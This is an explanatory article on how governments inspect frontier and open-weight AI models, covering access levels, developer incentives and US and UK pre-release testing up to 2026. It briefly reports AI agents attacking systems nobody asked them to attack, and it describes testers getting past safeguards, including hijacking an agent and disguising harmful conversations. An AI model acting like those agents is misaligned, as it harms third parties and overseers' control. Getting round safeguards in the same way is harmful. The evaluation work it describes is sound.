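# Government inspection of frontier and open-weight AI models: access, incentives and the role of research organisations

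## What does it mean for a government to inspect an AI model?

In a government inspection of AI, a public body, or someone acting on its behalf, examines an AI model or the company that runs it. For example, a government might want to know whether a model that a developer has finished training and plans to release next month could help someone attack a power grid. Officials could ask the developer, which has probably run some tests already. They could ask to use the model themselves and test it on a mock-up of a power station's computers. They could also ask who inside the company already uses the model, how well the company protects it from theft, and what would make the managers call off the release. Each request would produce different evidence, and the developer might refuse any of them.

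Something close to this happened in April 2026, when the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, on two simulated computer networks. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's office network, and taking it over requires 32 steps that would take a human about 20 hours. The other, "Cooling Tower", imitates the industrial control technology that runs power plants and factories, as the technology news site The Decoder explained. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model took over the office network in 3 of 10 attempts and failed on Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of that simulation, so the test did not measure its skill with control equipment. By May, a newer version of the model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first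 model to do so, UK AISI reported.

Even that result would answer only part of the question for the government in the example. The simulated networks had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. UK AISI said it could not be sure that Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system.

### Models, weights and release

A general-purpose AI model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. It is made of simple processing units that pass signals to one another through connections, and the strength of each connection is called a weight. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model makes fewer mistakes. For practical purposes the finished weights are the model, because anyone who has them can run it and alter it. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability at a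 given time.

Developers add safeguards to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Some are part of the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse. Others are separate filters that check the model's inputs and outputs.

Releasing a model means making it available to people outside the company. In a closed-weight release, the developer keeps the weights, and customers use the model through an app or a programming interface. The developer can then watch for misuse, tighten a filter or withdraw the model. In an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, says open-weight models greatly benefit research and people with few resources. It also warns that nobody can recall these models, that their safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run them without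 monitoring.

The Chinese company Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 this way on 16 June 2026. The US government's testing centre later assessed it, according to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. A government can download such a model without permission, but by then attackers can download it too.

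In practice, "pre-deployment testing" means testing before public release. A developer can use a model internally long before releasing it, so this testing may come after the model has already been in use for some time.

### The model, the product and the company

Most people use AI models only through products built around one or more of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. An inspector can examine the model, the product or the company behind it, including the company's staff, security arrangements and ways of making decisions. Examining one of these may not reveal what an inspector would find in the others.

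If an inspector asks ChatGPT or a similar product how to disable a substation and it refuses, the refusal shows that the safeguard worked that time, but not what the model knows. To find that out, the inspector needs a version of the model with the refusals and filters switched off. That version matters because it is roughly what a thief would have after copying the weights and removing the safeguards. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that when evaluators can use only the commercial version, its safeguards can hide the model's real abilities, and its usage limits may prevent them from running enough trials for a statistically sound result.

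Testing the bare model cannot show whether the safeguards on the finished product would stop a determined user, who might rephrase a request or break it into innocent-looking steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that both methods still sometimes work. Testing the bare model also cannot show what it can do when connected to tools. Mythos Preview carried out its attacks in a setting where UK AISI had given it network access and told it to attack. If the same model had been limited to a plain chat window, it could only have given advice.

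Other dangers do not show up in tests of a model or a product. However well the public version refuses harmful requests, a foreign intelligence service could copy the weights from a badly protected server, an engineer could run the model internally with its safeguards off, or a manager could overrule the safety team to meet a launch date. To learn about these dangers, an inspector has to read access records and minutes and talk to staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for examining the whole organisation because harm can arise even from a model that no outsider ever uses. It uses the term "abstraction error" for testing one component and drawing a conclusion about the whole. Examining only a company's paperwork can also mislead, since a company with excellent records may have built a model with a dangerous ability that nobody thought to look for.

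### Evaluation, audit and inspection

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. A recent example is DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry knowledge that could be used for good or harm, which the American company Scale AI built with the US government's testing centre. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly, with the best at about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Models usually answered questions even when they recognised them as potentially dangerous.

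Evaluations of this kind often try to measure "uplift", the help a model gives beyond what the user already knows. For the power grid, uplift is the quantity the government cares about, because a model that recites a textbook adds little for someone who owns the textbook. Measuring it is hard enough that the US government is still working out how. A draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which a presidential order of 29 September 2026 made the federal government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported.)

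An audit checks a company's claims or practices against a stated standard. For example, a developer might promise not to release any model that can break into industrial control systems. An evaluation can establish whether a new model has that ability, and an audit can establish whether the developer ran the evaluation and kept its promise. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, to do most of this work, partly so that society does not depend on governments having enough technical skill. Inspection, by contrast, involves the state, directly or through someone acting for it. An inspection may include evaluations and audits, or consist of little more than reading documents.

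How much an inspector can find out depends partly on access to the model, which people in the field sort into three levels:

- With black-box access, the inspector sends requests to the model and sees only its outputs.
- With grey-box access, the inspector also sees some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to different possible words.
- With white-box access, the inspector sees the weights and internal computations in full, and can retrain the model to see how it changes.

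### Who does the inspecting

The American testing centre is part of NIST, within the Commerce Department, and has had three names in about three years. It was set up as the US AI Safety Institute after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that provided for access to major new models before and after release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reported its renaming by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its agreements with developers have always been voluntary. Its evaluations focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and its allocation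 is $10 million a year.

UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, does similar work for the British government and has tracked the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Its authority comes from legislation, unlike that of the American and British bodies. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's briefing on the scientific report of the same name, gave 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers.

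Research organisations are bodies that study AI systems and belong to neither the developer nor the government. Brundage and colleagues are affiliated with many of them. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce test models. University groups, such as those at MIT and Cambridge, develop and publish methods. GovAI and the Institute for Law and AI study policy and law, and Epoch AI collects data on the industry. AVERI, where Brundage works, focuses on auditing. Scale AI is a company that builds tests for both industry and government, so it falls outside this group.

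### What the developer knows and the government does not

Regulators can obtain many products and test them directly. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, draws a comparison with the federal road safety agency, which runs cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. Any agency can buy a car, but it cannot buy an unreleased model, or the weights of a closed-weight model even after release.

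A developer knows what data went into training, how earlier versions behaved, which tests its staff ran and which of those went badly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outsiders know little of this about most advanced models, and least of all about the systems that companies use only internally. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since the same details would help a competitor or a thief. But it leaves officials relying on the word of a company that wants to sell its product. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* that AI developers will be tempted to hide evidence that their products are harmful, as tobacco companies did for about fifty years.

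The developer's knowledge has limits too. New abilities sometimes appear without warning, and users have often discovered what a model could do only after its release. In some areas the government knows more than the developer. An AI company has no particular reason to know how grid operators defend their networks, and Anderljung and colleagues observe that only a few people in government may have the expertise to judge a biological weapons risk. In the DualChem project, the government chose chemistry as the subject and Scale built the test. To answer the question about the power grid properly, the developer and the government would need to combine their knowledge.

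Whether that happens is usually up to the developer. Brundage and colleagues say that access to non-public information depends on individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees and which give the developer much influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work. Time alone can be a severe constraint. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and Apollo Research each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anderljung and colleagues go further, saying that whoever controls access has a de facto veto over scrutiny of any kind.

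The US government's side of the arrangement is also hard to see. The White House finalised a framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework is voluntary, so what American officials learn about a model before its release depends in good part on what the company expects to gain by letting them inspect it.

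## Why do companies have little incentive to let governments inspect their models?

A developer that lets a government inspect an unreleased model bears nearly all of the burden, while much of the benefit goes to the public and to other AI companies. This is the main reason developers of closed-weight models tend to offer less access than inspectors want. Developers that publish their weights have given up most of their choice over how much access to offer. Inspection does have real benefits, though, and in autumn 2026 several chief executives publicly asked for more of it.

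### What inspection costs a developer

The most obvious disincentive is that inspection can delay a model's release. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators may get no time, a few days, or more than 20 working days with a model before its release. Some of that time adds no delay, because the developer's own staff are still testing. But 20 working days is four weeks, which may be a good part of the time a new model remains the best on sale when several companies keep overtaking one another. The developer also cannot predict the length of the delay, because an inspector who finds a problem will want the company to fix it.

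Inspectors also learn things that competitors would pay for. Even grey-box access can reveal more than the developer intended, because an evaluator may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design from the probabilities it assigns to words. An evaluator who works for several companies can unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next. A leak to attackers would be worse, because someone who has studied a model's filters, or retrained the model to remove its refusals, knows which harmful requests it can answer and how to get past the safeguards.

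Charnock and colleagues think such leaks are unlikely and list ways to prevent them, such as temporary accounts, document rooms on the company's premises and non-disclosure agreements. Brundage and colleagues add that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to break into their systems. Secrecy is therefore a weaker excuse for refusing inspection than it first appears. However, the precautions take staff time, often from people the company needs for the release.

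An inspection also creates a written record that can be used against the company in court. Suppose an inspector reports in March that a model helped a tester write working malware. The company adds a filter and releases the model in April, and in June someone uses it to attack a hospital. The hospital's lawyers will ask for the March report, because it shows that the company knew about the risk. Without an inspection, the company could argue that it did not know, although a court might find that it should have. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists legal liability among four obstacles that developers face in sharing safety information. The others are loss of intellectual property, damage to reputation, and having no assurance that competitors will share too.

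Companies also have reason to worry about a government inspector because the inspector's employer can restrict their products. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which runs the US testing centre, used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw two models, according to the legal publication Lawfare. Nothing about the case shows that voluntary testing led to the restriction, but a developer's lawyer would have noticed that the same department held both powers.

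Finally, giving a government access sets a precedent. A company that gives one government three weeks with an unrestricted model will find it awkward to offer less to another government, or to the same one next time. Voluntary testing might also turn into a system of permits. According to *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive urged American lawmakers that month to fund testing at the Commerce Department and to reject any requirement for approval before release.

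### What a developer gains

The most direct gain is free testing by people the company could not easily hire. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI, as the US centre was then called. The agreements let evaluators from across the government examine a model with its safeguards reduced or removed and send the developer feedback, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Government specialists in nuclear weapons or foreign hacking groups may recognise a danger that the developer's staff would miss. This is most useful to a company that wants to find problems before its customers find them.

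Inspection can also improve a company's reputation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice it has adopted. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He says the same sometimes happens with customers and the media. This is one executive's account of his own company, and he also says that commercial competition against such practices is "very real". But it describes a plausible reward for the company that acts first, and competition for AI researchers is a strong incentive.

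Governments could also encourage inspection by buying only from developers that accept it. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) outlined such a scheme for security standards in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study from the research organisation RAND. They expected the scheme to achieve a medium level of compliance. It would reach only companies that want federal contracts, and some of them would stop seeking contracts if the requirements were too strict. Brundage and colleagues recommend using government purchasing in a similar way to encourage audits. They also want governments to decide what insurers must cover, so that companies need insurance for AI-related risks.

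A company may accept voluntary inspection to avoid a law it would like less, since legislators have less reason to write one if they believe voluntary testing works. A large company can also gain because inspection is a greater burden on smaller rivals. Having five employees spend a month with inspectors would hardly matter to a company of several thousand, but it would occupy a tenth of the staff at a company of fifty. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict security rules could create barriers for small firms.

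The American testing framework of August 2026 also put smaller companies at a disadvantage. The White House briefed large developers on it without publishing it, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI labs were unhappy. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* had already pointed out that companies outside the briefing would face a complicated decision about whether to opt in. Inspection can therefore be a relatively light burden for the companies best able to shape it, though this does not mean that the large companies asked for the secrecy.

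Some of these gains go only to the company that agrees to inspection, but others, such as avoiding a harsh law, also go to competitors that refuse.

### Two companies that both refuse

The numbers in this example are invented. Alder and Birch are competing developers, and each is about to release a model that would earn it $100 million. Inspection changes those earnings in three ways:

- It costs the inspected company $20 million in delay, staff time and legal risk.
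- It makes customers and lawmakers more confident about AI in general. Each inspection is worth $15 million to both companies, including one that refused.
- If only one company agrees, its model comes out later than the other's, and customers worth $10 million go to the company that refused.

| | Alder earns | Birch earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both agree | $110 million | $110 million |
| Only Alder agrees | $85 million | $125 million |
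| Only Birch agrees | $125 million | $85 million |
| Both refuse | $100 million | $100 million |

Alder earns $15 million more by refusing, whatever Birch does. If Birch agrees, Alder earns $125 million by refusing and $110 million by agreeing. If Birch refuses, Alder earns $100 million by refusing and $85 million by agreeing. Birch can reason the same way, so both refuse and each earns $100 million, although each would earn $110 million if both agreed. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the last of the four obstacles that Kolt and colleagues describe.

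Four things could lead both companies in the example to accept inspection. A law that required both inspections would leave each company $10 million richer. A government contract open only to inspected companies would work if it was worth more than $15 million to each. Kolt and colleagues suggest a bond that developers would pay in advance and get back gradually as they took part in good faith, and a bond of more than $15 million would have the same effect here. If the public became so worried that each inspection was worth more than $30 million to each company, instead of $15 million, each would agree even if the other refused.

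Real companies release models repeatedly, so they could in principle cooperate without a law. Alder could accept one inspection and continue only if Birch does the same. For this to work, each company has to see whether the other's inspection was serious, and the contracts are usually private. Competition law may also get in the way, since rivals are not free to agree on how quickly they will release products. Amodei says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.

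### Why customers do not punish silence

According to an old argument in economics, companies should volunteer for inspection anyway. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both published in 1981, argue that buyers should suspect any seller who withholds evidence about a product, and that this suspicion should force nearly all sellers to disclose what they know.

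In a hypothetical market, five developers have models that would score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 on a safety inspection. Each developer knows its own score. Customers know the five scores but not which developer has which, and they pay more for a model they believe is safer.

1. If nobody publishes a score, customers treat every model as average, which is 60.
2. The developer with 100 is better than that, so it publishes its score.
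3. Customers now know that the silent developers have 20, 40, 60 and 80, an average of 50. The developers with 60 and 80 are losing out, so they publish as well.
4. That leaves 20 and 40, an average of 30, and the developer with 40 publishes.
5. Only the developer with 20 is still silent, and everyone knows why.

Economists call this process unravelling. It depends on several conditions that AI companies do not meet. If they did, a government would hardly need legal powers to inspect their models, because a refusal would be as informative as a bad result.

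This process runs to the end only if publishing is cheap. Suppose an inspection costs each developer the equivalent of 25 points of its score. The developer with 100 still gains by publishing, since it ends up with 75 instead of 60. The developer with 80 ends up with 55, which beats the 50 that customers would otherwise assume. But the developer with 60 would end up with only 35, so it does better to stay silent and be assigned 40, the average of 60, 40 and 20. The process stops there, and customers cannot tell a fairly good model from the worst one. If the cost rises to 45 points, even the best developer stays silent. The economist Robert Verrecchia worked out a general version of this result in 1983.

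Developers also have to know their own scores, and customers have to know that developers have them. If some developers have never run the test, customers can't tell whether a silent developer has a bad result or no result, so a developer with a bad result can stay silent without revealing it. Ronald Dye, another economist, analysed this case in 1985. The problem is especially awkward for AI because developers choose which tests to run. A company that has never checked whether its model can help make a nerve agent has no result to disclose. Kolt and colleagues make a related point about the law, which is that some developers may avoid rigorous testing if they must disclose the results of safety tests. A duty to disclose therefore needs a duty to test alongside it.

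A developer also has to be able to prove a good result, because passing a government inspection does not help much with customers if the government keeps the findings to itself. ABC News reported in November that the American centre had stopped publishing its research during 2026, and Congress had been asking why since August.

Finally, customers have to draw the right conclusion from silence, and they often do not, even in very simple conditions. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a lab experiment for *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). In each round, one participant, the sender, saw a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender could show it to a second participant, the receiver, or say nothing, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was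 higher.

Senders showed high numbers and often hid low ones. If unravelling had worked, they would have shown every number from 2 to 5, and receivers would have guessed 1 whenever a sender showed nothing. But receivers were not suspicious enough and guessed too high when they saw no number, so senders with low numbers gained by hiding them. For example, a receiver who treats silence as no information will guess 3, the average, which is better for a sender with a 1 or a 2 than revealing it. Senders' expectations of receivers' guesses were accurate on average, so they were not hiding low numbers by mistake. Receivers became more sceptical when they repeatedly found out the true number after guessing.

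In the experiment, disclosure was free and everyone knew that the sender had seen the number. Buyers of AI products face a harder problem. They also seldom get the feedback from which the receivers learned to be suspicious, because most will never find out what a developer's unpublished tests showed.

Even a perfectly suspicious customer might not care whether a model has been inspected. A firm that buys an AI model to write its software wants good software. If the same model helps a stranger attack a power grid, the firm loses nothing unless it loses power itself, so it has little reason to pay more for a model that an inspector has checked for that danger. This seems to me the most serious gap in the argument, since the dangers that governments most want to inspect for fall mainly on people who are not the developer's customers. Mitch and colleagues examined seven American schemes for enforcing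 security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The bodies that set up these schemes did so because they believed market forces would not produce enough protection.

### What companies did after making promises

Researchers could observe this behaviour when the White House persuaded 15 companies to make eight voluntary commitments on AI in 2023. The commitments included testing by outsiders, sharing information about risks with governments, and protecting unreleased model weights. In July 2024, Apple became the 16th company to join.

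Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions based on their wording. A company scored one point for each question where documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

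Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. These scores may understate what companies do, because they have good reason to keep their security measures private and the researchers counted undisclosed work as not done. The commitment also hardly applied to some of the 11, which build few models of their own. The scores measure what companies disclosed publicly, and on that measure the promises produced very uneven results.

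The six highest scores went to the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. They are large, closely watched companies, which fits the idea that reputation matters, although they can also afford more people to write reports. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the scheme more than the companies, because the commitments were often vague, nobody was responsible for checking them, and there was no penalty for breaking them.

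At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies made a second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include evaluation by outsiders. By January 2026 such evaluations had become a normal part of releasing a frontier model. But Charnock and colleagues found that, besides the short deadlines, evaluators often got only black-box access and little technical information. Companies kept the promise in a way that took little time and revealed few secrets, which is roughly what one would expect from the drawbacks listed earlier.

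A newer study, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), covers the 2023 and 2024 commitments and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's own safety policies. It rates these arrangements as "failing" on four of six dimensions and "strained" on the other two. The companies write the commitments, decide which risks count and choose the tests, and they can change any of this on their own. No outside body can make them justify a decision. When one company weakens its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow. Unlike the earlier scores, these ratings assess how well the whole arrangement is designed, so they cannot show whether any particular company behaved better in 2026 than in 2024.

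### The chief executives who asked for inspection

In September 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies began to ask for scrutiny that, if the argument so far is right, they should have resisted. OpenAI asked Congress to pass mandatory rules, including independent assessment and pre-release evaluations (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). It also supported the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would require outside audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). On 12 September the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

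Amodei went furthest in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, whether or not any competitor did the same. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and report incidents. He also asked governments to require other frontier companies to match this.

Much of this fits the two-company example, in which Alder would refuse inspection on its own but vote for a law that applied to both companies, because it earns $110 million under the law and $100 million without it. So a company that supports mandatory inspection or an industry-wide inspection body has not shown that it would accept inspection on its own. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry-wide body that would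 test advanced models before release. The talks began before the September alarm and followed a July essay in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body similar to the one through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves.

OpenAI's request for more money for the American testing centre is also weaker evidence than it looks that the company wants to be inspected. ABC News reported that OpenAI had made the request by August. Taxpayers would pay for the testing, every competitor could receive it too, and no company would have to accept it. In June, Altman had presented the funding as an alternative to compulsory approval. Still, the request suggests that OpenAI does not simply want a weak inspector. The centre cannot test models very thoroughly on its present budget, and with several times as much money it would find more problems in OpenAI's models.

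Anthropic's unilateral commitment is the real exception, since the company accepted burdens that its competitors could avoid. The commitment falls short of government inspection because the evaluators come from research organisations such as METR, and the government has no part in choosing them. But an evaluator who works inside the company can see much more than one who has a few days with a finished model, and the company cannot easily take back what the evaluator has learned.

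One thing that changed was the expected harm from an accident. In the summer, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. This became known as the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. Amodei wrote that a more capable group with similar aims could cause catastrophic damage, and that every developer should act as if the incident had happened to it. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher then resigned with a public warning about the danger to humanity. In terms of the example, public confidence became scarcer, so each inspection was worth more to the company that agreed to it.

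The likely alternative to voluntary inspection also changed. With no law in prospect, a company that declines inspection can expect to be left alone. Once Congress is discussing audits, the company may face inspection designed by somebody else, which gives it a reason to volunteer and help with the design. The timing of OpenAI's change fits this explanation. It opposed required approvals in June, but three months later, after the incident with its own agents, it was asking for mandatory evaluations. Anthropic had moved earlier. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei was calling in June for compulsory third-party testing and an agency with the power to block dangerous models, because of what Mythos Preview had shown about hacking.

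In PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators said that the two companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader loses less than its pursuers if everybody slows down together. The share sale could make Anthropic more or less willing to accept inspection, because investors may value an outsider's assurance that the company is well run, but they also want growth. Huamani and Chan reported that OpenAI said it would not sell shares in 2026 while its safety work continued, which would be an expensive decision to make only for public relations.

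Outsiders can't easily establish a company's motives for allowing inspection, and those motives may matter less than they seem to, because a company that invites evaluators in to impress investors still gives them access. But this kind of incentive can fade. If a year passes without another serious incident, public worry may decline and the bills in Congress may stall, while inspection will bring the same delay and exposure as before.

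The federal government did little to make the new incentives last. On 29 September President Trump published an accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and by November his administration had not said how it would monitor them, ABC News reported. The 2023 commitments had the same weakness. In November Amodei proposed a federal law requiring risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. Until Congress passes a similar law, an American developer that finds inspection too expensive can offer less of it.

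## How has voluntary government testing worked in the United States and Britain?

The British and American testing centres have mostly obtained unreleased models by asking developers for them. Some developers have let the centres work inside their safeguards for months, with the protections switched off, while others have given them only a few days. In September 2026, a request from the White House interrupted Britain's access.

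### The first agreements and tests

Britain sought voluntary testing before the United States did. At the AI safety summit it hosted in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments could test their models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has evaluated frontier systems since that month, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But the tests were harder to arrange than to agree on, and Politico reported in April 2024 that, of the leading developers, only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to testing before release.

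The American centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), gained access to models through written agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The agreements also covered joint research into measuring and reducing risks. NIST said the centre planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart.

The first model that the two institutes tested together was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024. Staff began with a set of practice tasks and read the results for signs that a badly worded prompt or a broken tool was holding the model back. They fixed those problems and then ran the full tests. In many of them the model worked as an agent in an isolated computer environment, with a command line and other software, until it finished the task or ran out of attempts. NIST's *Pre-Deployment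 Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* compares its scores with those of three models that were already public:

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best of the other models |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level hacking challenges (UK) | 36% | 29% |
| Improving other AI models (US) | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% |

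All the American hacking challenges were public, so a model's training data could have included the solutions. UK AISI had 47 challenges, 32 of which were private.

Without tools, the model did worse than human experts on most kinds of biology research question, but with the right software it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. CAISI got past the model's safeguards in most cases using published methods, and UK AISI found that it could get past them routinely.

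The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the release. In its account, NIST mentions no change that Anthropic made in response. The institutes offered no verdict on the model, and in their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that it was safe or fit for release. They had spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and they expected users with more time to find better techniques.

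The institutes tested OpenAI's o1 in a similar way before its release on 5 December 2024. This time, specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also read the model's attempts at hacking. o1 solved 45% of the American challenges at least once in ten tries, compared with 35% for the best of the other models. But the institutes tested an early version that differed somewhat from the one released to the public. It lacked some planned safeguards and often made mistakes when using tools (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The evaluators worked around these mistakes and cautioned that a version better at using tools might score higher.

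### What companies handed over in 2025, and what they fixed

By 2025 the institutes were also attacking safeguards that the companies were still building. From May to August, UK AISI tried to get past the protections that were meant to stop OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological misuse. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the company provided:

- unreleased prototypes of the safeguards
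- versions of the models with some of their refusals removed
- its internal rules on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations for danger

OpenAI also turned off individual protections during the tests and stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts. The OpenAI and UK AISI teams met about once a week. UK AISI would find a way past the safeguards, OpenAI would strengthen them, and the testers would try again.

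UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI retrained some filters, corrected product settings that had let harmful material through unchecked, and changed how it enforced its rules. By the end, an attacker needed sophisticated techniques to develop a method that worked across many harmful requests, and doing so set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded.

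CAISI examined a different danger, that someone could hijack ChatGPT Agent while it was working for another person. Its evaluators had early access to the product but attacked it after release. They found two security flaws and at first thought neither was useful to an attacker. But when they combined the flaws with a way of tricking the AI model, the attack worked about half the time. In some circumstances it could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. A testing programme that ended at launch could have missed it.

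Anthropic gave both governments several versions of the filters that protect its models, along with models at every level of protection, from none to the full set. This let testers develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it as they added the protections back. They could see the filters' scores as they worked, and at critical times they were in touch with Anthropic every day. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how Anthropic repaired several weaknesses. The company also redesigned the structure of its safeguards after testers found a way to disguise harmful conversations, because blocking that one method would have left similar ones open.

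Both companies published their accounts on 12 September 2025, and each chose what to include. NIST also said that CAISI's work had led to concrete security improvements. But all the changes the companies described were to safeguards or product security, and neither company gave an example of a release it had delayed or cancelled because of what a government found.

UK AISI spent months working on OpenAI's safeguards but had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that autumn. The companies' incentives may partly explain the difference. Work on safeguards improves the product a developer sells, while testing for dangerous abilities mainly informs the government and may delay the launch.

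By testing many models over time, governments can also learn how quickly a danger is growing, even if no single test changes a release. UK AISI reported that models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks 50% of the time on average by late 2025, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allowed testing in classified settings. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers had frequently supplied models with their safeguards reduced or removed. NIST did not say how many of the evaluations took place before a model's release, and the total seems to include some done afterwards.

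The older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were still in force, but CAISI had renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* described a sharp change in an administration that had favoured fast innovation with few restrictions. The day before the announcement, there had been reports that the White House was considering a system for clearing new models before release.

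### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed a milder measure on 2 June. Much of Executive Order 14409 concerns the defence of government and private computer networks. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to design a way of testing frontier models. The order, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out these steps:

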